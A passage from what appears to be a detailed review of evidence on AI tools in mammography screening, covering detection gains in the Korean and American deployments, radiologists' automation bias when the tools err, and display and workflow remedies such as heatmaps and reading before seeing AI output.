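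Looking at the mammogram a second time probably doesn't explain the whole gain. In European programmes, a second radiologist increases the number of cancers found by 6–15%, and the same person looking twice within minutes should add less than a second radiologist would. But CAD also did well in studies of this kind. Lehman and colleagues trace the optimistic estimate of a 20% gain partly to a study of 12,860 women in which radiologists recorded a reading, saw the CAD marks and read again. They didn't find that gain in their own comparison of ordinary practice.

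The design favours AI in another way. If a specialist first wanted to recall a woman but changed their mind after seeing a low AI score, she would have had no further tests, and any cancer would probably have gone undetected. The study could therefore count the cancers AI helped to find, but hardly any that it led a specialist to dismiss. Specialists did drop some recalls, since the number of recalled women without a cancer diagnosis fell from 977 to 973 despite any new false alarms from the tool.

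The types of cancer also matter. Of the 17 extra cancers, 11 were invasive and six were in situ.

| Cancers found by specialists | Before seeing AI | After seeing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive ductal, grade I | 15 | 20 |
| Invasive ductal, grade II | 27 | 30 |
| Invasive ductal, grade III | 16 | 16 |
| Not spread to the lymph nodes | 60 | 70 |
| Spread to the lymph nodes | 14 | 14 |

(The grades cover the most common kind of invasive cancer, and lymph node results were not available for every woman.)

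None of the extra cancers found with AI were grade III or had spread to the lymph nodes. Chang and colleagues see this as a sign of earlier detection, which is plausible because the specialists had already found nearly all of the more advanced cancers. But most of the extra invasive cancers in MASAI were grade I too, and the same doubt about overdiagnosis applies here.

The researchers plan to use the national cancer registry to count the cancers that appeared in the two years after screening. If AI led to earlier diagnosis of cancers that would soon have been found anyway, this count should be lower than usual, although AI-STREAM has no separate group without AI to compare it with. The final results are due some time after 2026, according to *The AI-STREAM Study*.

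### A two-stage workflow at 109 American sites

The largest American evidence comes from a single deployment of DeepHealth's software at 109 sites in California, Delaware, Maryland and New York. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this study, called ASSURE. All the women had tomosynthesis, for which the evidence from laboratory tests is weaker than for ordinary mammograms.

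This workflow uses AI twice. While the radiologist reads, the software draws boxes around suspicious areas and rates the examination as minimal, low, intermediate or high suspicion. If the radiologist decides against a recall but the software's score is above a set threshold, the examination goes to a breast imaging specialist for a "safeguard review". A specialist who agrees with the software discusses the case with the first radiologist, who makes the final decision.

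The reviews covered 16,763 examinations, or 8% of the total. The workflow therefore gives a single-reader clinic a second reader for the cases most likely to need one, and adds about 800 readings per 10,000 examinations.

Louis and colleagues compared 370,692 examinations from September 2021 to May 2022, before the practices began using the software, with 208,891 from August to December 2022. They left out the first two months of use, while radiologists were learning the system. Detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, an increase of 21.6% (95% confidence interval 12.9% to 31.0%). Recalls rose from 10.6% to 11.1%, and the share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 4.4% to 5.0%. For each extra cancer detected, the practices recalled about five more women without cancer.

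Radiologists found about 200 extra cancers in the second period. Even if the safeguard reviews accounted for all of them, that would be about 80 reviews for each extra cancer. In GEMINI, where senior readers did similar reviews after double reading, there were 122 reviews for each extra cancer.

The study also helps fill a gap in the evidence on different groups of women. A quarter of the examinations were of Black women, and the researchers had planned in advance to report results for them and for women with dense breasts. Detection rose by 20.4% among Black women and by 22.7% among women with dense breasts, close to the overall figure, though the confidence interval for Black women runs from 4% to 40%.

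### Did AI bring general radiologists up to specialist level?

In July 2026, *Radiology* published a second analysis of the same deployment, which analyzed 60 general radiologists separately from 35 breast imaging specialists. McCabe, Louis and colleagues (2025) had presented the main results at a conference, in *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance*. They adjusted the figures for the women's age and other characteristics, the time since their last mammogram, and each radiologist's experience and workload.

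With AI, general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, an increase of about a third. The specialists' rate rose from 4.47 to 4.76, which could be due to chance (Hall 2026, *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*). General radiologists read about 70% of American screening mammograms, so a gain of this size would matter a great deal.

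They also recalled more women, 10.40% instead of 9.06%. Per 1,000 examinations, they recalled 13 more women and found 1.2 more cancers, which means they recalled roughly ten more women without cancer for each extra cancer found. The share of recalled women who had cancer still rose, from 3.38% to 3.89%, because it had been so low.

Axente (2026), DeepHealth's communications director, presents these results in *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*. The title doesn't mention that a breast imaging specialist looked again at suspicious examinations that a general radiologist had passed as normal. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from specialists reading the general radiologists' hardest cases. Louis and colleagues say they could not separate the effect of the marks from that of the reviews. However, they cite an earlier laboratory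 test of the software without the reviews, in which radiologists' sensitivity rose from 80.8% to 89.6%, so the marks probably contributed to the improvement.

A clinic without specialists to do the reviews might not get the same result. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Simone Schiaffino and Andrea Cozzi welcome the improvement among general radiologists but question how efficient the reviews are.

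### Before and after, and the company's role

As with the Danish before-and-after figures, other changes between the two periods may have affected the result. The seasons differed, and the second period was further from the disruption of the pandemic. But the specialists worked at the same practices during the same months, and their detection rate rose by only about 6%. A general rise in detectable cancers should have raised both groups' rates, so outside changes are less likely to explain the general radiologists' gain of a third. This comparison is only a partial check because the specialists used the software too, and their rate before AI was uncertain (95% confidence interval 3.94 to 5.07).

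CAD did badly in its own before-and-after test at the seven facilities. The new workflow did better than CAD on both detection, which clearly rose, and recalls, which rose much less. Radiologists at the American sites had an older CAD program in both periods, so the study measures what the new workflow added to that program. The share of detected cancers that were in situ went up with CAD, but DeepHealth's *Large Scale Deployment of a Multistage AI Driven Workflow* reports no such increase with the new workflow.

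But publicly funded researchers did the CAD studies, while DeepHealth produced its own evidence. Seven of the nine people who wrote the ASSURE paper were DeepHealth employees or shareholders, and the other two were its consultants. McCabe, who led the *Radiology* study, is a data scientist there. DeepHealth treats the data and code as its intellectual property and does not share them, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The two papers also can't confirm each other, because they describe almost the same examinations.

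McCabe and colleagues accept that the radiologists may have recalled more or fewer women because they knew about the safeguard review. A radiologist might recall a woman with a doubtful mammogram to avoid being corrected by a colleague, or not recall her because they expected someone else to catch any mistake. Neither paper reports interval cancers, so nobody knows how many cancers the workflow still missed.

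Louis and colleagues explain that they could not run a double-blind randomised trial because radiologists know when they are using the software. But a trial can be useful without being double-blind. The radiologists in MASAI knew which group's mammograms they were reading, and randomisation still made the two groups of women comparable. Size would not have been an obstacle either. Under the researchers' assumptions of five cancers per 1,000 examinations and a 23% increase, a trial would need about 66,000 examinations in each group. The five practices in ASSURE do that many in under three months.

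### Other uses in American clinics

A clinic with one reader might also consider letting AI read some mammograms alone. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* describes a study from the University of California, Los Angeles, in which AI alone would have recalled almost twice as many women as the radiologists did. Nearly all the women whom the tool classed as normal were free of cancer, but so are nearly all women who are screened. If six women in 1,000 have cancer, a tool that called every mammogram normal would be right 99.4% of the time. Many of the false alarms were in the tool's intermediate category, where a radiologist's judgement would be most useful.

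AI can also shorten the wait for a diagnosis. American women often go home before anyone has read their mammogram and may wait weeks for further tests if it looks abnormal. These delays are a particular problem at safety-net hospitals, which treat many patients with little or no insurance. MedImaging's *AI-Guided Mammogram Triage Speeds Same-Day Breast Cancer Workup* (2026) describes a workflow in which AI picks out the women most likely to have cancer for immediate tests, which shortened the time to diagnosis. If a radiologist still reads every mammogram, a woman with cancer who gets a low AI score waits no longer than she would have without AI.

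## What do radiologists do when the AI is wrong?

When an AI tool fails to mark a cancer, the radiologist may miss it too and send the woman home with a normal result. When the tool marks harmless tissue, the radiologist may recall a healthy woman. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) uses the usual terms, calling the first mistake an error of omission and the second an error of commission.

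Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system despite contrary evidence in the image, can lead radiologists to accept a false mark or miss a cancer the AI didn't mark. But a radiologist who misses an unmarked cancer might have missed it anyway, because a tumour too faint for the software to detect is often too faint for people to see. To measure automation bias, researchers need to compare how radiologists judge the same mammograms with and without AI, which not every experiment does.

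### How a wrong result could affect the reader

| Explanation | What the radiologist does | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Less search | Looks less carefully where there are no marks, and never notices the cancer | Eye tracking in which readers look less at unmarked cancers |
| Less weight on one's own judgement | Notices the cancer but dismisses it because the tool didn't mark it | Readers who record a correct verdict, see the AI result and then change their minds |
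| Anchoring | Starts from the tool's score or category and adjusts it too little | Ratings of the same image that rise and fall with the suggested score |

We can't tell from a miss rate which of these explanations is right, and more than one may apply at once. The difference matters because making radiologists look for longer would not help those who had already seen the tumour and dismissed it.

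### The first demonstration

The earliest evidence in mammography concerns CAD, the older marking software. In a British trial, 50 readers each read 180 mammograms with and without a CAD program, and their average sensitivity and specificity hardly changed. The trial included too few program failures to study how readers responded to them, so for *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled 60 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer. The program had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, leaving nine of those mammograms unmarked and marking only the wrong places on the other 11.

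Twenty readers from the trial read this set with CAD and caught only 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers had 19 other readers read them without CAD.

| Mammograms | Women recalled, with CAD | Women recalled, without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
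| No cancer, with marks | 8% | 13% |
| No cancer, no marks | 6% | 12% |

(The readers without CAD did not see any marks. The rows group the mammograms by what the program had done.)

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. Excluding them raises the figures for unmarked cancers to 33% with CAD and 54% without it, so the figure is still lower with CAD.

The main weakness is that different people read with and without CAD, and the researchers could not assign them at random. The readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row, even when the program had marked the cancer correctly, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. But the gap between the two groups was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and only nine for correctly marked ones, which a general reluctance doesn't easily explain.

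These readers had some reason to rely on the absence of marks. In the trial's original sets, roughly one in seven unmarked mammograms came from a woman with cancer. In the new set it was one in three, and nobody had told the readers about the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the program had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful.

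The original trial's averages may also have hidden some harm. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the trial's data by reader skill and cancer difficulty. With CAD, the 44 less skilled readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, but the six most skilled readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The program had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the harder ones.

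The loss among the best readers is less certain than the confidence interval suggests, because the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the results. They also identified the best readers by their scores without CAD, and people who do unusually well once tend to do less well the next time (regression toward the mean). The six best readers caught about 40% of the hard cancers without CAD and 26% with it, close to the 29% that the other readers caught without it. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that regression toward the mean had much effect, because a reader's overall skill score was only weakly related to their sensitivity.

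### Wrong categories from a purported AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues told 27 radiologists that an AI system would suggest a BI-RADS category for each of 50 mammograms. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

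| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, inexperienced radiologists correctly rated two or three of the 12 mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong, and very experienced radiologists correctly rated five or six. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch says it was surprising that the suggestions affected even highly experienced radiologists.

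Experience gave more protection against errors of commission. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it much more than very experienced ones did. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern with brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 harmless findings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when AI had marked them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times.

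The falls of 37 to 60 points in the table don't measure how many cancers radiologists would miss. Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms that had correct suggestions with different mammograms that had wrong ones, and no one read either set without suggestions. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to classify, radiologists would have done worse on them anyway. A wrong category also doesn't always change what happens to the woman, since categories 4 and 5 both lead to a biopsy. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated and wrong so often.

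In a larger experiment, reported in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) asked 92 radiologists to classify both breasts on 15 mammograms. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions were deliberately wrong. Radiologists gave the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. They had to click a button to see each suggestion, and they were correct 65% of the time when they did and 61% when they didn't. The suggestions may therefore have helped slightly overall, even though more than a quarter of them were wrong. The comparison is imperfect, however, because radiologists may have skipped the suggestion when a case seemed easy.

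In a study of lung tissue samples, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those 120. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so counting every shared error as automation bias would overstate it. In the other 12, the pathologist had changed from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

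### British readers and a commercial tool

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026; full study in *Radiology*, July 2026) tested a real AI product, Lunit, on ten readers from the NHS screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later, while a camera tracked their eyes. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 mammograms from healthy women.

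The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader caught ten of these cancers without AI and five or six with it. Median specificity rose from 21% to 39% on the 14 healthy women with false marks. The median reader would have recalled 11 of these women without AI and eight or nine with it.

Surprisingly, false marks made readers less likely to recall healthy women, perhaps partly because many of the marks had low scores. The tool marked every region that scored 10 or more out of 100 and showed readers the score. AuntMinnie shows a healthy woman's mammogram with marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her when they read without AI, but only two did after seeing the marks. Readers may have found a score of 35 reassuring.

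A Swedish experiment with the same product supports another explanation, that AI made readers less willing to recall women in general. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used past mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists shared the double reading and consensus, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it.

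| Who judged the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% |
| The study's radiologists, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| The study's radiologists, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With so many cancers in the set, the study's radiologists recalled far more women than the original radiologists had. The researchers had set the tool's threshold for ordinary screening, and its output moved the radiologists part of the way back towards ordinary screening performance. They missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, as in the British test. If the British readers also began to require stronger evidence before recalling anyone, that would explain part of the 32-point fall. The British set included only six healthy women without marks, too few to check whether readers also recalled fewer of them.

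The 32-point fall may also be partly due to the order of the readings. All ten British readers read without AI first, so they might have recalled fewer women the second time even if they had still had no AI. The order seems unlikely to explain the whole fall.

### Did readers search less, or judge differently?

The eye-tracking results fit the idea of less search, but the differences are tiny. On the cancers that the tool had missed, readers fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Over a 25-second reading, that is less than one fixation fewer. Each fixation was also slightly shorter with AI on the healthy women with false marks, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. (AuntMinnie reports this result for the missed cancers, but the researchers' own abstract gives it for the false alarms.)

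In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the researchers' view that "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" led to undetected lesions. This is possible, but an average over the whole examination can't show whether readers looked at the tumour before calling the mammogram normal. Searching less is also not always harmful, since radiologists in the Dutch eye-tracking test looked at less of the breast with AI and still ranked the cases more accurately.

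Trafton Drew and colleagues in Boston found clearer evidence of reduced search using an artificial CAD system they built. AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* reports that people using the system spent much more time on marked areas and searched the rest of the image less completely. They found more of the marked targets and fewer of the unmarked ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

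Researchers can test whether people give up a correct judgement by asking for their answer before showing them the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate and answered again. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those changes (7% of all assessments) were from right to wrong. Searching less can't explain these 38 errors, because the experts had already reached the right answer. The rate must be higher than 7% when the AI's advice is wrong, since the 560 assessments include some where it was right.

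The Swedish radiologists changed their minds mostly about doubtful cases. When reading with AI, the first reader dropped the suspicion in 30% of the examinations they had rated 3 on a five-point scale without AI, and the second reader did so in 48%. They rarely dropped it in examinations rated 4 or 5. They seem to defer to the AI when unsure, although the two readings were six weeks apart and they may not have noticed some of the findings the second time.

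In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tried to measure the two effects separately. They trained 152 volunteers without medical expertise to look for cancers that the researchers had added to normal mammograms. A computer message beside the image, or the lack of one, indicated whether a cancer was present, and a third of these indications were wrong. The messages had a large effect on how willing people were to report a cancer, but no clear overall effect on how well they could tell images with a cancer from images without one. The images had no marks on them, so the experiment provides little evidence about how marks affect search.

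In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed a BI-RADS category after seeing AI output said about equally often that it had helped them see something they had overlooked, that they trusted it more than their first judgement, or that they had some other or unclear reason. When they changed only their confidence, they mostly said they trusted the AI more than themselves.

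There is also some sign of anchoring. In the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, the radiologists' average errors usually matched the AI's errors in direction and size, and were largest when the AI's suggestion was two categories off. But copying the suggestion would produce the same pattern. Overall, the evidence that AI changes readers' judgement is stronger than the evidence that it makes them overlook things, but much of it comes from pathology or from people who are not doctors.

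### How much AI must help to make up for these losses

Suppose 100 women with cancer attend screening and the tool misses ten of the cancers. This share is realistic for cancers that screening would find, since ESR's *Research Presentation Session* describes a commercial tool that correctly located 355 of 400 such cancers, or 89%. If readers' sensitivity for those ten falls by 32 points, as in the British test, they find 3.2 fewer cancers. To make up for that, they have to find 3.2 more among the other 90, which means a 3.6-point gain in sensitivity.

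If the tool misses a share *m* of the cancers and readers lose *L* points on those, they need to gain *mL* ÷ (1 − *m*) points on the rest to offset the loss.

| Share of cancers the tool misses | Gain needed if readers lose 10 points | Gain needed if readers lose 32 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 3.6 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 8.0 points |
| 35%, as in the British test | 5.4 points | 17.2 points |

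Readers could gain 3.6 points, since sensitivity in the Dutch test rose by 6.1 points for the cancers that the tool rated most suspicious. If it rose that much for the 90 cancers, readers would find 5.5 more and miss 3.2 that they would otherwise have found, for a net gain of about two. But readers who already catch 95% of the cancers that the tool marks can't gain more than five points, so the best readers have the least to gain and could more easily end up worse off.

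The AI tool in the Swedish experiment missed 31% of the cancers at its threshold. With AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers that they had missed without it, but missed 39 that they had found without it, so they found 23 fewer overall.

This calculation is rough because it needs averages, and the 32 points are a difference between two medians. It also counts only cancers. If AI reduces false alarms as well, a programme might accept a smaller gain in detection, or lower its threshold for recall and find more cancers with the same number of false alarms.

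### Why screening studies still find gains

A week after the British results appeared, *Radiology* published the American study in which general radiologists found about a third more cancers with AI. Both results could happen in the same clinic, because the British fall in sensitivity applies only to cancers that the tool missed, while the American increase applies to every cancer found. This explanation is simpler than Pesapane's argument, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, that both results are real and differ because of who was reading with the AI.

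AI errors are also much rarer in screening than in these experiments. In the earlier example, two readers without AI find 50 cancers among 10,000 women. A tool that misses a tenth of these would leave about five unmarked. If detection fell from 71% to 39%, readers would miss 45% of the cancers they would otherwise have caught, or about two of the five. In MASAI, the Swedish trial, the AI group found a net 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, which could easily include a loss of two.

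The rarity of cancer in screening could make automation bias either weaker or stronger. Radiologists recall women readily in a test with many cancers, so a tool tuned for ordinary screening lowers their sensitivity. In ordinary screening, the tool might instead raise sensitivity, since the original radiologists in the Swedish data caught 61% of the cancers and the tool alone caught 69%. On the other hand, Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that people miss a high proportion of targets that appear rarely. A screening radiologist also learns that a mammogram without marks is almost always normal, which gives them good reason to spend less effort on it.

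A second reader can catch some of the cancers the first reader misses, but how many depends largely on whether the second reader also sees the AI output. Suppose that, of the cancers the tool misses, each reader catches 71% when reading without AI and 39% when reading with it. Suppose also that the two readers work independently and that the programme recalls every woman whom either reader flags.

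| Who reads with AI | Share of these cancers that at least one reader catches |
|---|---|
| Neither reader | 92% |
| One reader | 82% |
| Both readers | 63% |

If both readers use AI, double reading only reduces the loss from 32 points to 29. Real readers tend to miss the same faint tumours, so all three figures are probably too high. Radiologists in the Swedish experiment still missed cancers despite double reading and a consensus discussion.

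Chance can exaggerate the harm as well. In the British CAD trial, readers changed their decision on about 28% of cases between readings with and without CAD, although their average performance stayed the same. Even if AI has no effect, readers will by chance miss some cancers with it that they caught without it. The 39 cancers lost in the Swedish experiment must include some of these, so the net loss of 23 is a fairer measure. This problem doesn't affect the British fall from 71% to 39% in the same way, because those figures cover all 14 cancers, whether or not the reader had caught them the first time. It would matter if the researchers had picked the 14 because these readers had found them.

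### What screening data can reveal about cancers lost this way

When a radiologist misses a cancer because the AI didn't mark it, nobody notices at the time. The cancer is found later, either between screens (an interval cancer) or at the next one, and the records don't show whether the radiologist would have caught it without AI. MASAI had slightly fewer interval cancers with AI, which is reassuring overall, but radiologists could still have missed some cancers through automation bias while AI helped them find a larger number.

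The Korean AI-STREAM study allows a more direct check, because its specialists recorded a verdict before they saw the AI result. Researchers could use the national cancer registry to look for women who later developed cancer after a specialist had chosen to recall them, seen a low AI score, and decided against it. This would identify cases where specialists changed their minds, but not whether AI makes them search less carefully, since they had already searched the images without it.

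The MASAI team's analysis of the control group's mammograms could reveal both kinds of loss. If, among cancers that the tool scored low, readers with AI caught a clearly smaller share than the control group's readers did, automation bias would be a likely cause, though in the AI group those examinations also had one reader instead of two. Results from the German PRAIM study, which was not randomised, hint at such a loss among examinations that its software tagged as normal.

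This is difficult to test because the tool misses few cancers. A trial needs about 37 such cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 71% to 39%. If the tool missed a tenth of the cancers in MASAI, that trial has just about enough. To detect a fall of ten percentage points, it would need about 350 in each group, and so nearly ten times as many women.

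## Which displays, reading orders and training reduce these errors?

A wrong AI result can lead a radiologist to search less carefully or to give up a correct judgement, and a remedy for one problem may not help with the other. For example, requiring radiologists to reach a judgement before they see the AI output should encourage them to search the whole image, but they can still give up a correct judgement once they see the output.

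| Remedy | How it should work | What researchers have tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Reading first | The reader reaches a verdict before the tool can influence it | Radiologists reading mammograms; vets reading X-rays of dogs |
| Heatmaps | The reader can check which part of the image influenced the tool | Radiologists reading mammograms, with mixed results |
| Alerts after a normal verdict | The tool stays silent unless it disagrees with a normal verdict | Radiologists in real screening, but not against other displays |
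| Fewer or better-chosen marks | The reader has less to dismiss | Mammograms, but with little direct comparison |
| Showing uncertainty | The reader knows when not to rely on the tool | Mammograms; one conference report on reading |
| Combining judgements by rule | The reader never sees the AI result | Stored human judgements on other tasks, with no mammograms |
| Training and warnings | The reader expects the tool's typical mistakes | Radiologists and other volunteers reading mammograms |

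### The Milan experiment

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tested both heatmaps and having radiologists read first, and published the results in *European Radiology* in 2026. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes the experiment. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. Half of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists read them first without AI, then with an AI tool that suggested a category similar to those in BI-RADS, and finally with both the tool and heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which areas most influenced the tool.

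The researchers shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category without telling the readers, which made those suggestions wrong but plausible. In each phase with AI, each reader therefore had 60 altered suggestions, or 360 across the group. In half of these readings, the suggestion appeared before the radiologist had decided, and in the other half, after an initial reading.

| How often readers followed the wrong suggestion | Suggestion came first | Suggestion came after the reader's own verdict |
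|---|---|---|
| AI category only | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
| AI category and heatmap | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

When the AI's suggestion came first, without a heatmap, the least experienced readers followed 41.7% of the wrong suggestions and the most experienced followed 30.0%. With heatmaps, the rate for the least experienced fell to 20.0%. Each of these groups had only two readers. In cases where the researchers had not altered the AI's suggestion, accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps.

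The heatmaps appear to have halved the errors, but the heatmap phase always came last. By then the readers were seeing the mammograms for the third time and had already used the tool once, so they may have learned to distrust it. Varying the order of the phases between readers would have separated the effect of practice from that of the heatmaps. The adjusted analysis also shows a smaller effect than the raw counts. When the advice came first, the adjusted odds of following wrong advice with heatmaps were 0.56 times the odds without them, compared with 0.38 times in the raw counts.

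The heatmaps may also have done so well because readers noticed that they didn't match the categories. The researchers altered the tool's categories, but the heatmaps presumably still reflected its original calculation. When a tool makes a mistake of its own, the same faulty calculation produces both, so readers wouldn't get that clue.

The experiment can't show how often radiologists follow wrong advice in screening, where cancer is rare and few tools are wrong 30% of the time. The researchers present it as a demonstration that these errors happen and that changing the display can reduce them.

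### How a heatmap is made

The Milan team used a common method called Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). As a neural network analyses a mammogram, it produces a set of coarse grids, each of which responds to a different visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how much the network's score for a category, such as "suspicious", would change if each value in a grid rose slightly, and uses the average change as that grid's weight. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the weighted grids together, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the mammogram.

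Suppose there are only two grids, with weights of 0.8 and −0.3. A square with values of 5 and 2 gets a heat of 3.4 (0.8 × 5 − 0.3 × 2) and appears red. A square with values of 1 and 4 gets −0.4, which becomes zero, so it has no colour.

A heatmap's squares are much larger than a speck of calcium, so they show only a rough location, and they don't explain the score. Pesapane warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing, and thinks it should prompt the radiologist to look again.

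Heatmaps often point to the wrong place, too. Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, reviewed 14 studies of methods for explaining AI results. None of the studies tested whether the explanations helped readers. In one, the hottest point of a Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the box that radiologists had drawn around the lesion 41% of the time. Two related methods achieved 30% and 35%. The figures were almost the same when the researchers counted only cancers that the network had classified correctly, so a misplaced hot spot is weak evidence that the tool has misclassified a lesion.

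### Two less favourable tests of heatmaps

In the experiment with 92 radiologists, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues randomly assigned some of them to see the AI suggestion alone, the suggestion with a heatmap, or the suggestion with a heatmap and a chart of features that had supposedly influenced the suggestion. The three groups' errors did not differ significantly. The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, but they looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%.

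Random assignment makes this comparison fairer than the one in Milan. But the experiment had seven groups of about 13 radiologists each, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Also, a senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, so they showed what a person found suspicious rather than how a network reached its result.

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022) tested heatmaps from a real network, made by covering one part of the image at a time and measuring how much the network's output changed. Four radiologists judged whether 200 masses, cropped from mammograms, were benign or malignant. Their accuracy was 75.0% without AI, 75.3% with the heatmap, and 77.8% once they also saw the network's answer and its level of certainty.

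When these radiologists changed an answer because of the heatmap alone, the change was wrong 55% of the time. They said the colours mostly followed the edge of the tumour, while the radiologists were looking for signs such as distorted tissue. The researchers added each piece of information in turn during one session, so the improvement at the last step may come partly from the radiologists looking at the same mass again.

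### Does it help to read first?

Many radiologists recommend forming an opinion before looking at the AI result. Pesapane calls this "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring, but in his experiment it made a difference of only four readings in 180. With so few readings, the true effect could range from a reduction of about 12 percentage points to an increase of about 8.

The small difference in favour of reading first could be misleading, because the two rates also measure slightly different things. When the suggestion came first, the readers who agreed with it may have included some who would have chosen that wrong category anyway, whereas when it came second, the researchers counted only readers who abandoned a correct verdict.

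Reading the mammogram before seeing the AI's output might do more to prevent incomplete searches than to stop radiologists doubting their own judgement. The Milan readers had to choose between neighbouring categories, which depends more on judgement than on noticing a hidden tumour, so we can't tell from the experiment whether reading first would help with cancers that the tool fails to mark. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite earlier studies of CAD in which marks shown from the start did more harm than marks shown after a first reading.

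*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) suggests that reading images before seeing the AI results has drawbacks. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. One group saw the AI results immediately, and the other had to give provisional answers first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely changed their answers. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

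Reading the images before seeing the AI output didn't take the vets any longer overall. However, the AI was more accurate than they were, so resisting its mistakes also meant losing some of its help. Breast specialists in AI-STREAM, the Korean study, used the same order and found 17 more cancers after seeing the AI output, so experienced readers don't always ignore good AI advice that comes after their own reading.

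### Alerts and marks

An alert that appears only after a radiologist judges a mammogram normal protects better than just having the radiologist read it before seeing the AI result. If the radiologist suspects cancer and decides on a recall, no AI result appears, so they can't drop the recall because of a low score. In PRAIM, the German screening study, 1,077 such alerts led readers to change a normal verdict. But PRAIM compared reading in Vara's viewer with reading in the usual software, so it doesn't show whether alerts work better than marks shown from the start.

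PRAIM's readers were also exposed to the tool's influence before they judged an examination, because the worklist showed which ones it had tagged as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* also describes a tab in the viewer that showed only the tagged examinations, one after another, for faster reading. A programme could keep the alerts and hide the tags, but it would probably lose some of the time saved.

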